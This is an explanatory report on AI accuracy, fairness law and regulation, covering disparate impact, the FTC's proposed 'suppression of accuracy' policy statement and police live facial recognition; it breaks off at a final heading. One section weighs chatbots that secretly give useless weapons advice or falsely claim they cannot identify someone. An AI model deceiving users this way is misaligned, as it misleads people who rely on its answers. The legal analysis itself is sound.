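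Other cases suggest that buyers often don't care much about accuracy. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a face recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent. It also describes how an Indiana governor kept an automated welfare system although denials of applications rose by 54 percent. Narayanan suspects that many employers don't care whether their hiring software works, since it saves money and provides a legal defense. If such buyers would have bought the tool anyway, making it more accurate does little to increase its use and is mostly a gain.

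Hartzog's later work creates a similar difficulty for his bolder claim. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog (2024) predicts that unless lawmakers intervene, companies will take all the data they can and people will get used to it, however the technology develops. If use of the tools will spread anyway, it is better that they make fewer mistakes.

Greater accuracy can even reduce harmful use. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' decisions to jail defendants before trial with decisions based on an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm could cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without any increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without any change in jailing. Its better predictions would reduce the harm from jailing if a government chose the first option, but not if it chose the second.

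None of this evidence measures how much use grows because a tool has become more accurate, and the bolder claim usually depends on that figure. Use of cheap software could plausibly triple, but that wouldn't show that greater accuracy was the cause. Narayanan himself says that the idea is hard to test, and that it is unclear whether the push for fairness makes matters worse or is merely ineffective.

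### The objection that AI often doesn't work

Raji and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from systems that work well. They argue that many deployed AI products don't work, yet scholars and legislators worry about what will happen if the products work too well. They call such fears "wishful worries," a term they take from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. A critic who warns that an algorithm can control voters helps advertise the product by repeating the vendor's sales pitch. The people the product is already hurting through ordinary failures get less attention.

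Relying on an automated system, Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for students who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent, but the government began canceling visas. About 12,500 people appealed, and 3,600 won.

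To show how varied such failures are, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They sorted the causes into four groups. The last column of this table, which is not part of their scheme, gives an assessment of how much improving the models would help.

| Type of failure | Example from Raji and colleagues | Would a more capable model help? |
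|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal | No, because a face doesn't contain the answer |
| Engineering failures | Idaho's formula for disability benefits, whose designers had to discard two-thirds of their records | Partly, but bad data and missing safeguards would remain |
| Failures after deployment | A search engine that presented things not to do during a seizure as advice | Often |
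| Communication failures | ScaleFactor, whose "AI" bookkeeping was mostly the work of human accountants | Partly, but sellers could still exaggerate |

In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly predict criminality from a face "with no racial bias." A debate about whether the software was unbiased would have missed the larger problem that nobody can predict criminality from a face.

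Raji and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that checking whether a product works should come before questions about its ethics. People will disagree about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, and the law already has ways to remove it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Discrimination cases also become easier, because an employer can hardly claim business necessity for a tool that doesn't predict job performance.

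This objection is strong against anyone who assumes a system works because its vendor says so. It is weaker against the half-measures argument, because Hartzog claims that a system would still be dangerous even if it worked equally well for everyone. The 283 cases don't show which kind of harm is more common, since Raji and colleagues chose only cases in which the technology had failed. They also argue that the law is easier to apply when AI fails. If so, it is presumably harder to apply when AI works, which supports Hartzog's view that working systems need their own rules.

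### How better models change the argument

Writing before ChatGPT existed, Raji and colleagues accepted that language models might help people spread misinformation, but thought that discussions of this danger tended to ignore the models' practical limits. They called fears of losing control over an autonomous agent "extremely premature" because those fears presumed that companies could get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal. Language models have since become far more capable. They now write convincing prose, complete long programming tasks and find real flaws in software, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss worries about those abilities as overestimating what the models can do.

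In the model of total harm, with the same invented harm values, correct uses account for only about 1.5 percent of the harm from a tool that is wrong 40 percent of the time. Their share rises to 16 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, half at 1 percent, and 91 percent at 0.1 percent. If use stays constant, total harm falls at each step, but a regulator who looks only at errors misses a growing share of the harm that remains.

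The objection still holds for many predictions about people. Tools that predict crime still learn from arrest records, which have the flaws described earlier, and from crime reports. Raji and colleagues point out that some victims are less likely than others to report crimes. A larger model trained on the same records will reproduce the same gaps. Hiring software has a similar problem. In 2021, journalists testing a video interview tool called Retorio found that it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. As of 2025, Narayanan knew of no vendor that had let outsiders check whether such products could predict job performance. Wrongful arrests after false face matches also show that errors are still a danger.

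More capable models can have these problems too. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists the same failures for general-purpose AI and warns that some may appear only in real-world use. Skill at one task can also hide failure at another. A language model might conduct a fluent, friendly job interview but do little better than chance at predicting who would be good at the job. Applicants and the employer would probably trust it more than the clumsy software of 2021.

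### The case for fairness rules

Bias rules prevent real injuries. In the model, cutting the error rate from 5 to 1 percent avoids 396,000 units of harm as long as use doesn't grow. Without such rules, some people would lose their benefits or their freedom, and a deeper critique of the system would be little comfort to them.

Evidence of bias can also lead an organization to drop a tool. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased by gender. Narayanan counts this among the movement's few clear successes. He also credits the movement with a change to a British police risk tool that had raised concerns about flagging too many people from poorer neighborhoods. He thinks none of these improvements would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

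Bias has also been an effective argument for restricting technology that people dislike for other reasons. According to Balayn and Gürses, the US moratorium on facial recognition was based on the idea that the software led to wrongful and biased arrests. They regret that automatic face recognition itself was questioned only in relation to privacy. But a supporter of the moratorium could reply that the argument succeeded. Privacy objections were older, and the evidence of bias probably gave legislators a reason to act that those objections had not. The evidence was quantitative, and voters already condemned discrimination and courts already recognized it. The disadvantage is that the case for such a restriction depends on the errors continuing. A legislator who voted for a moratorium only because the software misidentified Black people has no obvious reason to keep it once the software stops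 doing so.

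## Can the law forbid or alter an accurate output?

Discrimination law has a related weakness, because a tool is easier to defend the better it predicts. Legislators and courts have still forbidden some accurate predictions, usually by banning the use of a kind of information, however useful it is. Since 2025 the US government has opposed such limits, arguing that state laws against AI bias can make companies distort accurate outputs and deceive their customers.

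### How a disparate impact claim works

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had never shown that they predicted who would do the work well. The Court ruled unanimously against the company.

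Congress later wrote the steps of such a claim into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A rejected applicant must show that a particular practice, such as a screening tool's cutoff score, causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer about as well with a less unequal effect, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

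Employers often prove business necessity with a validation study, which compares people's scores with their later performance. Suppose a company hires 200 people without looking at their scores. A year later, 80 of the 100 high scorers are doing well, but only 40 of the 100 low scorers are. This result is good evidence that the score is related to the job. Accuracy also makes the applicant's last step harder, because few alternatives can match a very accurate tool.

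The defense is weaker if the tool accurately predicts something other than job performance, such as the ratings of prejudiced managers. *Griggs* offers little guidance on a test that works perfectly, because it concerned tests that nobody had shown to work.

### When fairness costs accuracy

Suppose an employer has 90 jobs to fill and uses the perfect hiring tool described earlier, which picks 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the employer would have to hire 50 people from group A and 40 from group B. It would turn away ten good applicants from group A and hire ten from group B who would do the job badly. Its decisions would be right for 180 of the 200 applicants instead of all of them.

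The conflict can disappear if the tool predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the figure of 30 comes from prejudiced managers, and 45 people in group B would actually do the job well. The tool overlooks 15 of them. If the employer hires ten of those 15 in place of ten good applicants from group A, it still turns away 15 good applicants, but the selection rates now meet the four-fifths rule. Accuracy measured against the managers' ratings falls from 100 to 90 percent, while accuracy measured against actual job performance stays at 92.5 percent.

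Title VII also limits how an employer may close a gap between groups. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact law can make an employer give up an accurate tool, and the employer generally can't avoid this by adjusting scores or lowering the cutoff for group B. It has to find another way of choosing people, such as a trial task, that has a less unequal effect.

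### Accurate predictions that the law forbids

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is stricter. It bars employers with at least 15 workers from using genetic information, which includes family medical history as well as genetic tests, in hiring, firing or promotion. It also bars health insurers from using this information to set premiums or decide whom to cover. A test can show with near certainty that a healthy 30-year-old will eventually develop Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. An employer about to spend years training her would find that prediction useful, but the Act provides no business necessity defense for acting on it.

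An accurate result does not excuse collecting the information either. Atlas, a warehouse company in Georgia, asked two workers for cheek swabs to find out who had been leaving feces around the building. The test cleared both men. They sued under the Act, and in 2015 a jury awarded them more than $2 million.

The ban in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act depends on where the information comes from. An AI system that detected the first signs of Huntington's disease from small changes in someone's typing would probably fall outside the ban, since typing is neither a genetic test nor a family history. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which restricts medical examinations of workers, might apply instead. The genetic information law does not cover life insurers.

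EU law bars insurers from charging men and women different prices, even when accurate statistics support the difference. A 2004 directive introduced the ban but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012. The court's reasoning was fairly narrow. It objected that the exception could last indefinitely in a directive whose purpose was equal treatment, and it did not find the statistics wrong.

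Suppose an insurer covers 200 drivers, half from a group that costs it 500 euros a year per driver and half from a group that costs 800. If it ignores overheads and charges each group its own cost, the prices are 500 and 800 euros. A common price would be 650. The insurer would still take in 130,000 euros, but each low-cost driver would pay 150 more and each high-cost driver 150 less. Some low-cost drivers may then decide that insurance is no longer worth it. If half of them leave, the average cost of the remaining drivers rises to 700 euros. Most drivers are legally required to carry insurance, which prevents much of this.

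Better prediction strengthens the case for sharing costs. Suppose the high-cost group's expenses all come from ten crashes a year, at 8,000 euros each. An insurer that knew which ten drivers would crash could charge each of them 8,000 euros and the other 90 nothing. Its prices would be perfectly accurate, but nobody would have insurance in the ordinary sense. This is a competence harm, since it arises only because the insurer predicts so well.

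A ban on one characteristic is hard to enforce against a model with many inputs. After the ruling, the European Commission advised insurers that they could still use factors correlated with sex, such as engine size, if these were risk factors in their own right. Suppose 80 percent of the high-cost group and 20 percent of the low-cost group drive cars with large engines, but engine size has no effect of its own on risk. Pricing by engine size gives premiums of 740 euros for large engines and 560 for small ones. The high-cost group then pays 704 on average and the low-cost group 596, which restores more than a third of the original 300-euro gap. Under the Commission's advice, engine size would not be allowed here because it only stands in for sex. But a regulator would have to work that out for each input, and a model with hundreds of inputs could restore most of the gap.

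### The American dispute over "truthful outputs"

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC set out to close its pending disparate impact charges that September, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The FTC and EEOC retreated further in 2026, as described earlier. Title VII has not changed, and rejected applicants can still sue.

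The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for draft legislation to override them. The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models."

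The word "truthful" suits some outputs better than others. It fits a chatbot's answer about the date of a battle, which is either true or false. It is an odd word for a recommendation to interview someone, which may be wise or foolish, even though the prediction behind the recommendation may turn out right or wrong.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 AI act. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It argued that the act compelled AI developers to discriminate, in violation of the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Three days later the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the act until the state had finished its rulemaking and the court had ruled on the challenge. By PPC Land's account, the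 order also covers any legislation amending the act, so it may affect the replacement too.

The example of the employer with 90 jobs gives the Justice Department's argument some support. A developer who fears liability because its tool selects 60 people from group A and 30 from group B might push the tool toward 50 and 40 by treating applicants differently according to their group. But the 2024 act covered only "unlawful" impacts, and a developer could also respond by checking whether its tool predicts the right thing. The April order did not decide the constitutional question.

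### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC responded to the executive order on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commissioners approved the proposal 2-0. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

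The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that would probably affect their decisions. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC argues that companies, by marketing their AI systems as tools for solving problems, have "explicitly and implicitly" promised the best output they can reasonably achieve. On this reasoning, consumers expect accuracy unless told otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal without telling them is probably deceiving them.

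The company's motive makes no difference. The FTC's examples include a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company that changes its outputs because of public pressure or state law. But the FTC does not treat an ordinary mistake alone as deception, such as when a chatbot invents a court case because of its technical limits.

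A company can sell a system that is often wrong, provided it doesn't overstate how good the system is, but it may be liable for deliberately making an accurate system less accurate. This is almost the reverse of a law about harm caused by errors. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, doubts that the distinction between unintended and deliberate inaccuracy will last, because developers may become able to prevent invented answers as the technology improves, and leaving them in would then be a design choice too.

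A company can avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing what it is doing. A line in the terms of service is not enough. According to PPC Land, the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect.

This exception matters less for some products than for others. A company that sells hiring software can tell employers that it has adjusted the tool to reduce unlawful discrimination, and most would probably welcome this. A chatbot has millions of users who ask about subjects from tax to medieval history, and its developer would have to work out which of many design choices those users don't expect.

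The FTC's evidence about what users expect is thin. It cites a finding that users accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90 percent of the time, which PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. But people may skip checking because they are busy or the question doesn't matter much, so the finding doesn't show that they believe accuracy was the developer's only goal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organizations, points to surveys showing widespread distrust of AI and notes that the FTC cites no case in which compliance with a state AI law or civil rights protections deceived anyone.

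Several critics accept part of the theory. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, calls it a genuine concern that systems may pursue goals materially different from those consumers expect. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he supports several elements of the proposal but argues that others depart from the FTC's established approach. Moriarty stresses that the legal analysis concerns claims *about* AI models, not statements *by* them. A company may build a chatbot with any politics it likes if it doesn't promise the opposite. But the FTC treats nearly every seller of AI as having implicitly made such a promise.

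Moriarty also points out that the same reasoning could protect users from nonpolitical harms. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their own interest, not an advertiser's, or to use their personal information only for the purpose they gave it for. A chatbot that is very good at selling an advertiser's products causes competence harm, and the FTC's theory could apply if the developer hid its arrangement with the advertiser.

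### Can the FTC override state law?

Federal law can override state law, even if Congress has not expressly said so, when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act has no provision expressly overriding state law, but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers would obviously conflict with Section 5.

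The disclosure exception undermines this argument. If a state law makes a company adjust its hiring tool, the company can obey both laws by making the adjustment and telling its customers. Moriarty concludes that only the obstruction argument is left, and that even this is hard to make because disclosure would also satisfy the FTC Act's purpose. He adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of obstruction "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for Virginia.

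Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, give the most detailed legal reply in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They point out that a policy statement has no force of law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the Federal Communications Commission had relied on its own policy principles without the necessary authority from Congress. The FTC's proposal cites one preemption case, about a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The groups note that Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over those pipelines, whereas the FTC Act contains only a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

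Colorado's current act is also a strange target for the FTC. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) writes that the act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models." That describes the repealed 2024 act better than its replacement, which dropped the duty of care against discrimination. The FTC's best argument is probably that the new act can make AI companies liable for discrimination that arises when their customers use the system, an objection reported in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A cautious developer might alter its outputs to avoid this liability. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or otherwise arranged, and only if the discrimination is already illegal.

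Even if the preemption argument fails in court, the proposal could change what companies do. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears it will discourage companies from complying with older civil rights laws as well as new AI laws. The theory can't override Title VII or the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, since both are federal laws. A hiring model that ignores family medical history to comply with the latter might be less accurate, but customers would hardly consider themselves deceived. This supports the Massachusetts Attorney General's argument that people expect the products they buy to comply with the law.

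### Does removing bias make a system less accurate?

The FTC assumes that efforts to avoid a disparate impact can reduce accuracy, but many of its critics disagree. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, says the claim that bias correction reduces accuracy is false. The Massachusetts Attorney General writes that none of the changes companies make to comply with discrimination law reduces a model's accuracy.

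That is too strong, because the employer with a perfect tool and 90 jobs could meet the four-fifths rule only by making worse decisions. But where a tool misreads one group's résumés, correcting it can improve both accuracy and fairness. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gives the example of a tenant screening system that accepts white applicants but rejects similarly situated Black ones. Fixing such a system would probably make it more accurate, but the harm there comes from errors, so the example doesn't apply to a system that is right about everyone and still favors one group.

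The FTC would be mistaken to assume that a model's original output is accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law doubts that systems can reliably forecast human behavior at all. If a score is mostly noise, altering it suppresses little accurate information.

### What would accuracy mean for a language model?

For many uses of a language model, there is nothing to measure accuracy against. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that looks for tumors, because a biopsy can show whether each tumor was there. They consider the idea vaguer for software that evaluates job applications, and "incoherent" for a language model as a whole. Individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but the model's overall behavior can't be, just as a search engine's ranking can't be accurate.

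They explain that a language model's accuracy, in the strict technical sense, is how well it matches the probabilities of words in its training text, which is different from truth. If most of the text repeats a popular myth, a model can match it perfectly by repeating the myth. There is also no original, neutral version to return to. A model that has learned only to continue text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, so developers train it further to answer questions, take turns in conversation and prefer some kinds of answer over others, which requires people to decide which answers are better.

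The FTC partly accepts this. It acknowledges that AI systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, and that the exact line between bias and acceptable output "may be difficult to draw." It could also reply that it doesn't need to measure a whole model's accuracy to prove deception. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral and a leaked memo showed that its engineers had trained it to favor one party, the memo and the advertisement would be enough. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF themselves accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

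The groups' objection is much stronger when there is no specific promise. If the FTC relies on a general expectation of the "best" output, a government agency has to decide what the best output on a contested question would have been, which raises a First Amendment problem. The groups compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers either to convince an agency that they put accuracy first or to print a prominent disclaimer. They also point out that a future FTC with different politics could use the same power over answers on climate science or vaccines.

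Some opponents of state AI regulation agree. *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026), from a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of Colorado's law and of a patchwork of state rules. But Purnell and Thierer distinguish a state imposing its ideology on AI systems from a company choosing its own, which they regard as protected speech. They ask whether video game makers would also have to declare their political preferences. The ACLU (2026) takes a narrower view, that only some uses of AI models are protected speech. A chatbot's essay on immigration is much closer to speech than a score that decides whether someone gets an apartment.

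Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would prefer factual disclosures. For example, a developer might have to publish its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. That text already exists, so the developer wouldn't have to describe its own values or admit to suppressing accuracy. But the model may have learned things in training, including goals, that the system prompt doesn't reveal.

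### Refusals that protect other people

Developers also restrict accurate outputs to prevent harm. The Massachusetts Attorney General points out that many AI companies try to stop their models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, even when the training data would allow it. The federal government delayed the release of some models because they could find security flaws.

PPC Land notes that the FTC does not define the boundary between routine safety training and improper steering. The last three rows of this table are therefore inferences from the FTC's general reasoning, not positions it has taken.

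| What the model does | Likely treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a fact wrong because of technical limits | Not deceptive in itself | FTC's proposal |
| Secretly slants a factual answer toward its developer's politics | Probably deceptive without a prominent notice | FTC's proposal |
| Recognizes a stranger in a photo but openly declines to name her | Probably not deceptive | Inference |
| Recognizes her but falsely tells the user that it can't | Possibly deceptive | Inference |
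| Gives deliberately useless weapons advice while seeming to help | Possibly deceptive | Inference |

An open refusal doesn't mislead users about the answer, because they know the model is withholding it. A user could still complain if the company had advertised a chatbot that answers everything. Otherwise, many users probably expect some refusals, especially when companies publish their rules. A false claim of ignorance is harder to defend, since the user may conclude that the stranger can't be identified.

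Deliberately useless weapons advice comes closest to what the FTC describes, because the company has secretly put another goal ahead of the user's request. It might have a good reason, since a would-be attacker who is openly refused knows to look elsewhere, while a plausible wrong answer wastes his time. But a chemistry student with an innocent question could get the same answer and rely on it. A prominent warning that the model may give false answers about dangerous chemicals would help the student, but it would also alert the attacker. The company could avoid most of this legal risk by refusing openly.

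A state law that required refusals, such as one barring chatbots from naming private individuals in photographs, might also attract a federal challenge. Read literally, Executive Order 14365 targets such a law as much as Colorado's, because a correct name is a truthful output. The FTC's theory would be a weak basis for a challenge, however, because a chatbot can comply by refusing openly, which deceives nobody.

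The theory also doesn't obviously cover the woman in the photograph, because she isn't the one using the chatbot. The theory is based on what the user reasonably expects, and the user may want only her correct name. A more accurate answer makes her worse off.

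## How does the law treat facial recognition that rarely makes mistakes?

Like the woman in the photograph, people who walk past a police camera are affected by a system that serves someone else. Live facial recognition, which compares each passer-by with a list of wanted people in real time, now produces very few false matches. Rules about error therefore help only a few of the millions of people it scans, and anyone else who objects needs a different legal argument.

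### From a face to an alert

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses facial recognition. In this April 2026 judgment, the High Court ruled on a challenge to the Met's policy.

Before a deployment, officers draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for. Software turns each person's photo into a template, a set of numbers representing the face. As people walk past the camera, the software makes a template of each face, compares it with the templates on the list, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds a preset threshold, which has been 0.64 in London since July 2024, the software alerts officers nearby. They compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as enough for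 an arrest.

If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the officers' screens. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and most footage within 31 days.

London's cameras therefore don't identify everyone who passes, unlike the camera over the march in earlier examples. But the difference is mostly in the settings. If the watchlist included every driver's license photo and no data were deleted, the same software could record who attended a march.

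### How often it is wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software. In 2018 it found that the best programs failed in 0.2 percent of searches of a database of more than 12 million people, down from 4 percent in 2014. Its 2019 study of demographic differences found that many programs, when comparing one photo with another, produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for some groups than for others. West African, East African and East Asian faces had some of the highest false match rates. But some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups when searching a database.

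Street cameras work in worse conditions. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software using footage from real deployments. At a match threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged 1 in 6,000 passers-by when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and 1 in 60,000 when it held 1,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by sex or race at that threshold. At lower thresholds it found more false matches for Black people, so equal treatment depends partly on a setting that the police control.

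Results on the street have been even better. Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024, and none among the 453 alerts in the rest of that year. According to the Met's annual figures, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, eight of which were for Black people.

About 13.5 percent of Londoners are Black. If false alerts fell on Londoners at random, the chance that eight or more out of ten would be Black is well below 1 in 100,000. But the software can only mistake a passer-by for someone on the watchlist, and it is more likely to confuse two people of the same race. A watchlist with many Black people on it, or a camera in an area where many Black people live, could therefore produce this pattern even if the software distinguished faces of every race equally well.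 If, for these reasons, half of false alerts were expected to fall on Black passers-by, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about 1 in 18. Ten cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and the eight people were wrongly flagged in either case.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, still has concerns about accuracy. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In November 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which were accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Some of the recommendations concern checks for accuracy and bias, but others,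 such as clear senior oversight, would matter even if the software were perfect.

### What an error rate leaves out

Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that ended in the fall of 2026. The system produced nine false alerts, which the police describe as an error rate of 0.00065 percent. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated that rate.

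The false alert rate depends heavily on the denominator. In London in 2024, false alerts amounted to 0.003 percent of faces scanned but 2.1 percent of alerts, which is 700 times as high. The lower rate is a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the higher one, which is the chance that the alert is wrong.

Neither number includes wanted people whom the camera misses, roughly one in ten in the National Physical Laboratory's test, or correct alerts that lead to a fruitless stop. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 stops don't count as errors, because the camera identified the people correctly. A stop can also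 be a mistake when the match is right, for instance if a court has canceled a warrant but the watchlist still includes it.

The figures also say nothing about how many people the police scan for each useful result:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
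| All Met deployments, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | Over 3,100 |
| Western Australia, five months in 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | About 11,300 |
| British Transport Police, London rail stations | Over 500,000 | 0 | No arrests |

These are counts of faces, so a commuter who passes a camera every day appears many times.

The British Transport Police's facial recognition trial cost £320,000 and produced only one false match, but no arrests came directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). A regulator who looked only at accuracy would have rated it above the Met's deployments, which led to hundreds of arrests. The British Transport Police has since extended the trial to Underground stations.

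### The case for using it

Those arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape, kidnapping and sexual assault. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, and offenses linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. The arrests are a solid result, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that the cameras help, because it might have happened without them. Crime may have been falling in similar areas too.

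The technology can also help people who aren't suspects. The Met puts missing people on some of its watchlists, and police in Western Australia used their cameras to find ten people for welfare checks.

Accurate cameras may even spare innocent people some of the trouble that older methods cause. Roughly seven in ten street searches by police in England and Wales lead to no further action. If a camera points officers to someone with an outstanding warrant, they have less reason to stop people on a hunch. This benefit depends on officers making fewer of those stops.

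The public generally supports police use of facial recognition but is uneasy about it. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 57 percent of respondents considered police use of live facial recognition acceptable, and 83 percent considered it acceptable for finding serious offenders. In *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, Jaffer (2026) reports more recent polling in which most Londoners had concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance. People can want the police to find serious offenders and still dislike having their own faces scanned.

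### Do people change their behavior?

In the same 2019 survey, 38 percent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using the technology, though they may not act as they said they would.

Research on online surveillance provides better evidence of actual behavior. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30 percent after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, although reading the articles was legal. Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed activists and others about surveillance in general in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where the political risks are greater than in London. Interviewees described people censoring themselves and avoiding contact with others.

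None of this research compares accurate cameras with inaccurate ones. If accuracy does make self-censorship worse, the effect must depend on what people believe about the camera. Deleting a marcher's template prevents a record of her movements, but she may still stay home if she doesn't know that the software deletes it or doesn't trust the police to leave that setting alone.

### The Bridges case

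In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition near him on a shopping street in Cardiff and at a protest outside an arms fair. He won on three grounds. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Its assessment of the data protection risks was deficient. It had also not taken the reasonable steps required by the Equality Act 2010 to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

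The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police lost on this point because they hadn't checked whether it was. The manufacturer had kept the training data confidential, and the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty to check.

Bridges lost his argument that the scans were disproportionate. The court considered the effect on him negligible, since he was not on the watchlist and nobody stopped him. It added that similar effects on other people did not make the effect on him weigh more, which Holgate and Farbey summarize as a matter of "judgment not multiplication."

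That conclusion is a serious obstacle for anyone who objects to accurate surveillance. In the model of total harm described earlier, a small harm per correct use becomes a large total when there are enough uses. The Court of Appeal rejected adding up harms this way, at least for brief scans that leave no record. The Met's own policy for officers is closer to the model, because it treats a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

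South Wales Police now has a better record on errors. A police representative quoted by Computer Weekly said there had been no false alerts for several years and that facial recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales.

### What the court decided in Thompson and Carlo

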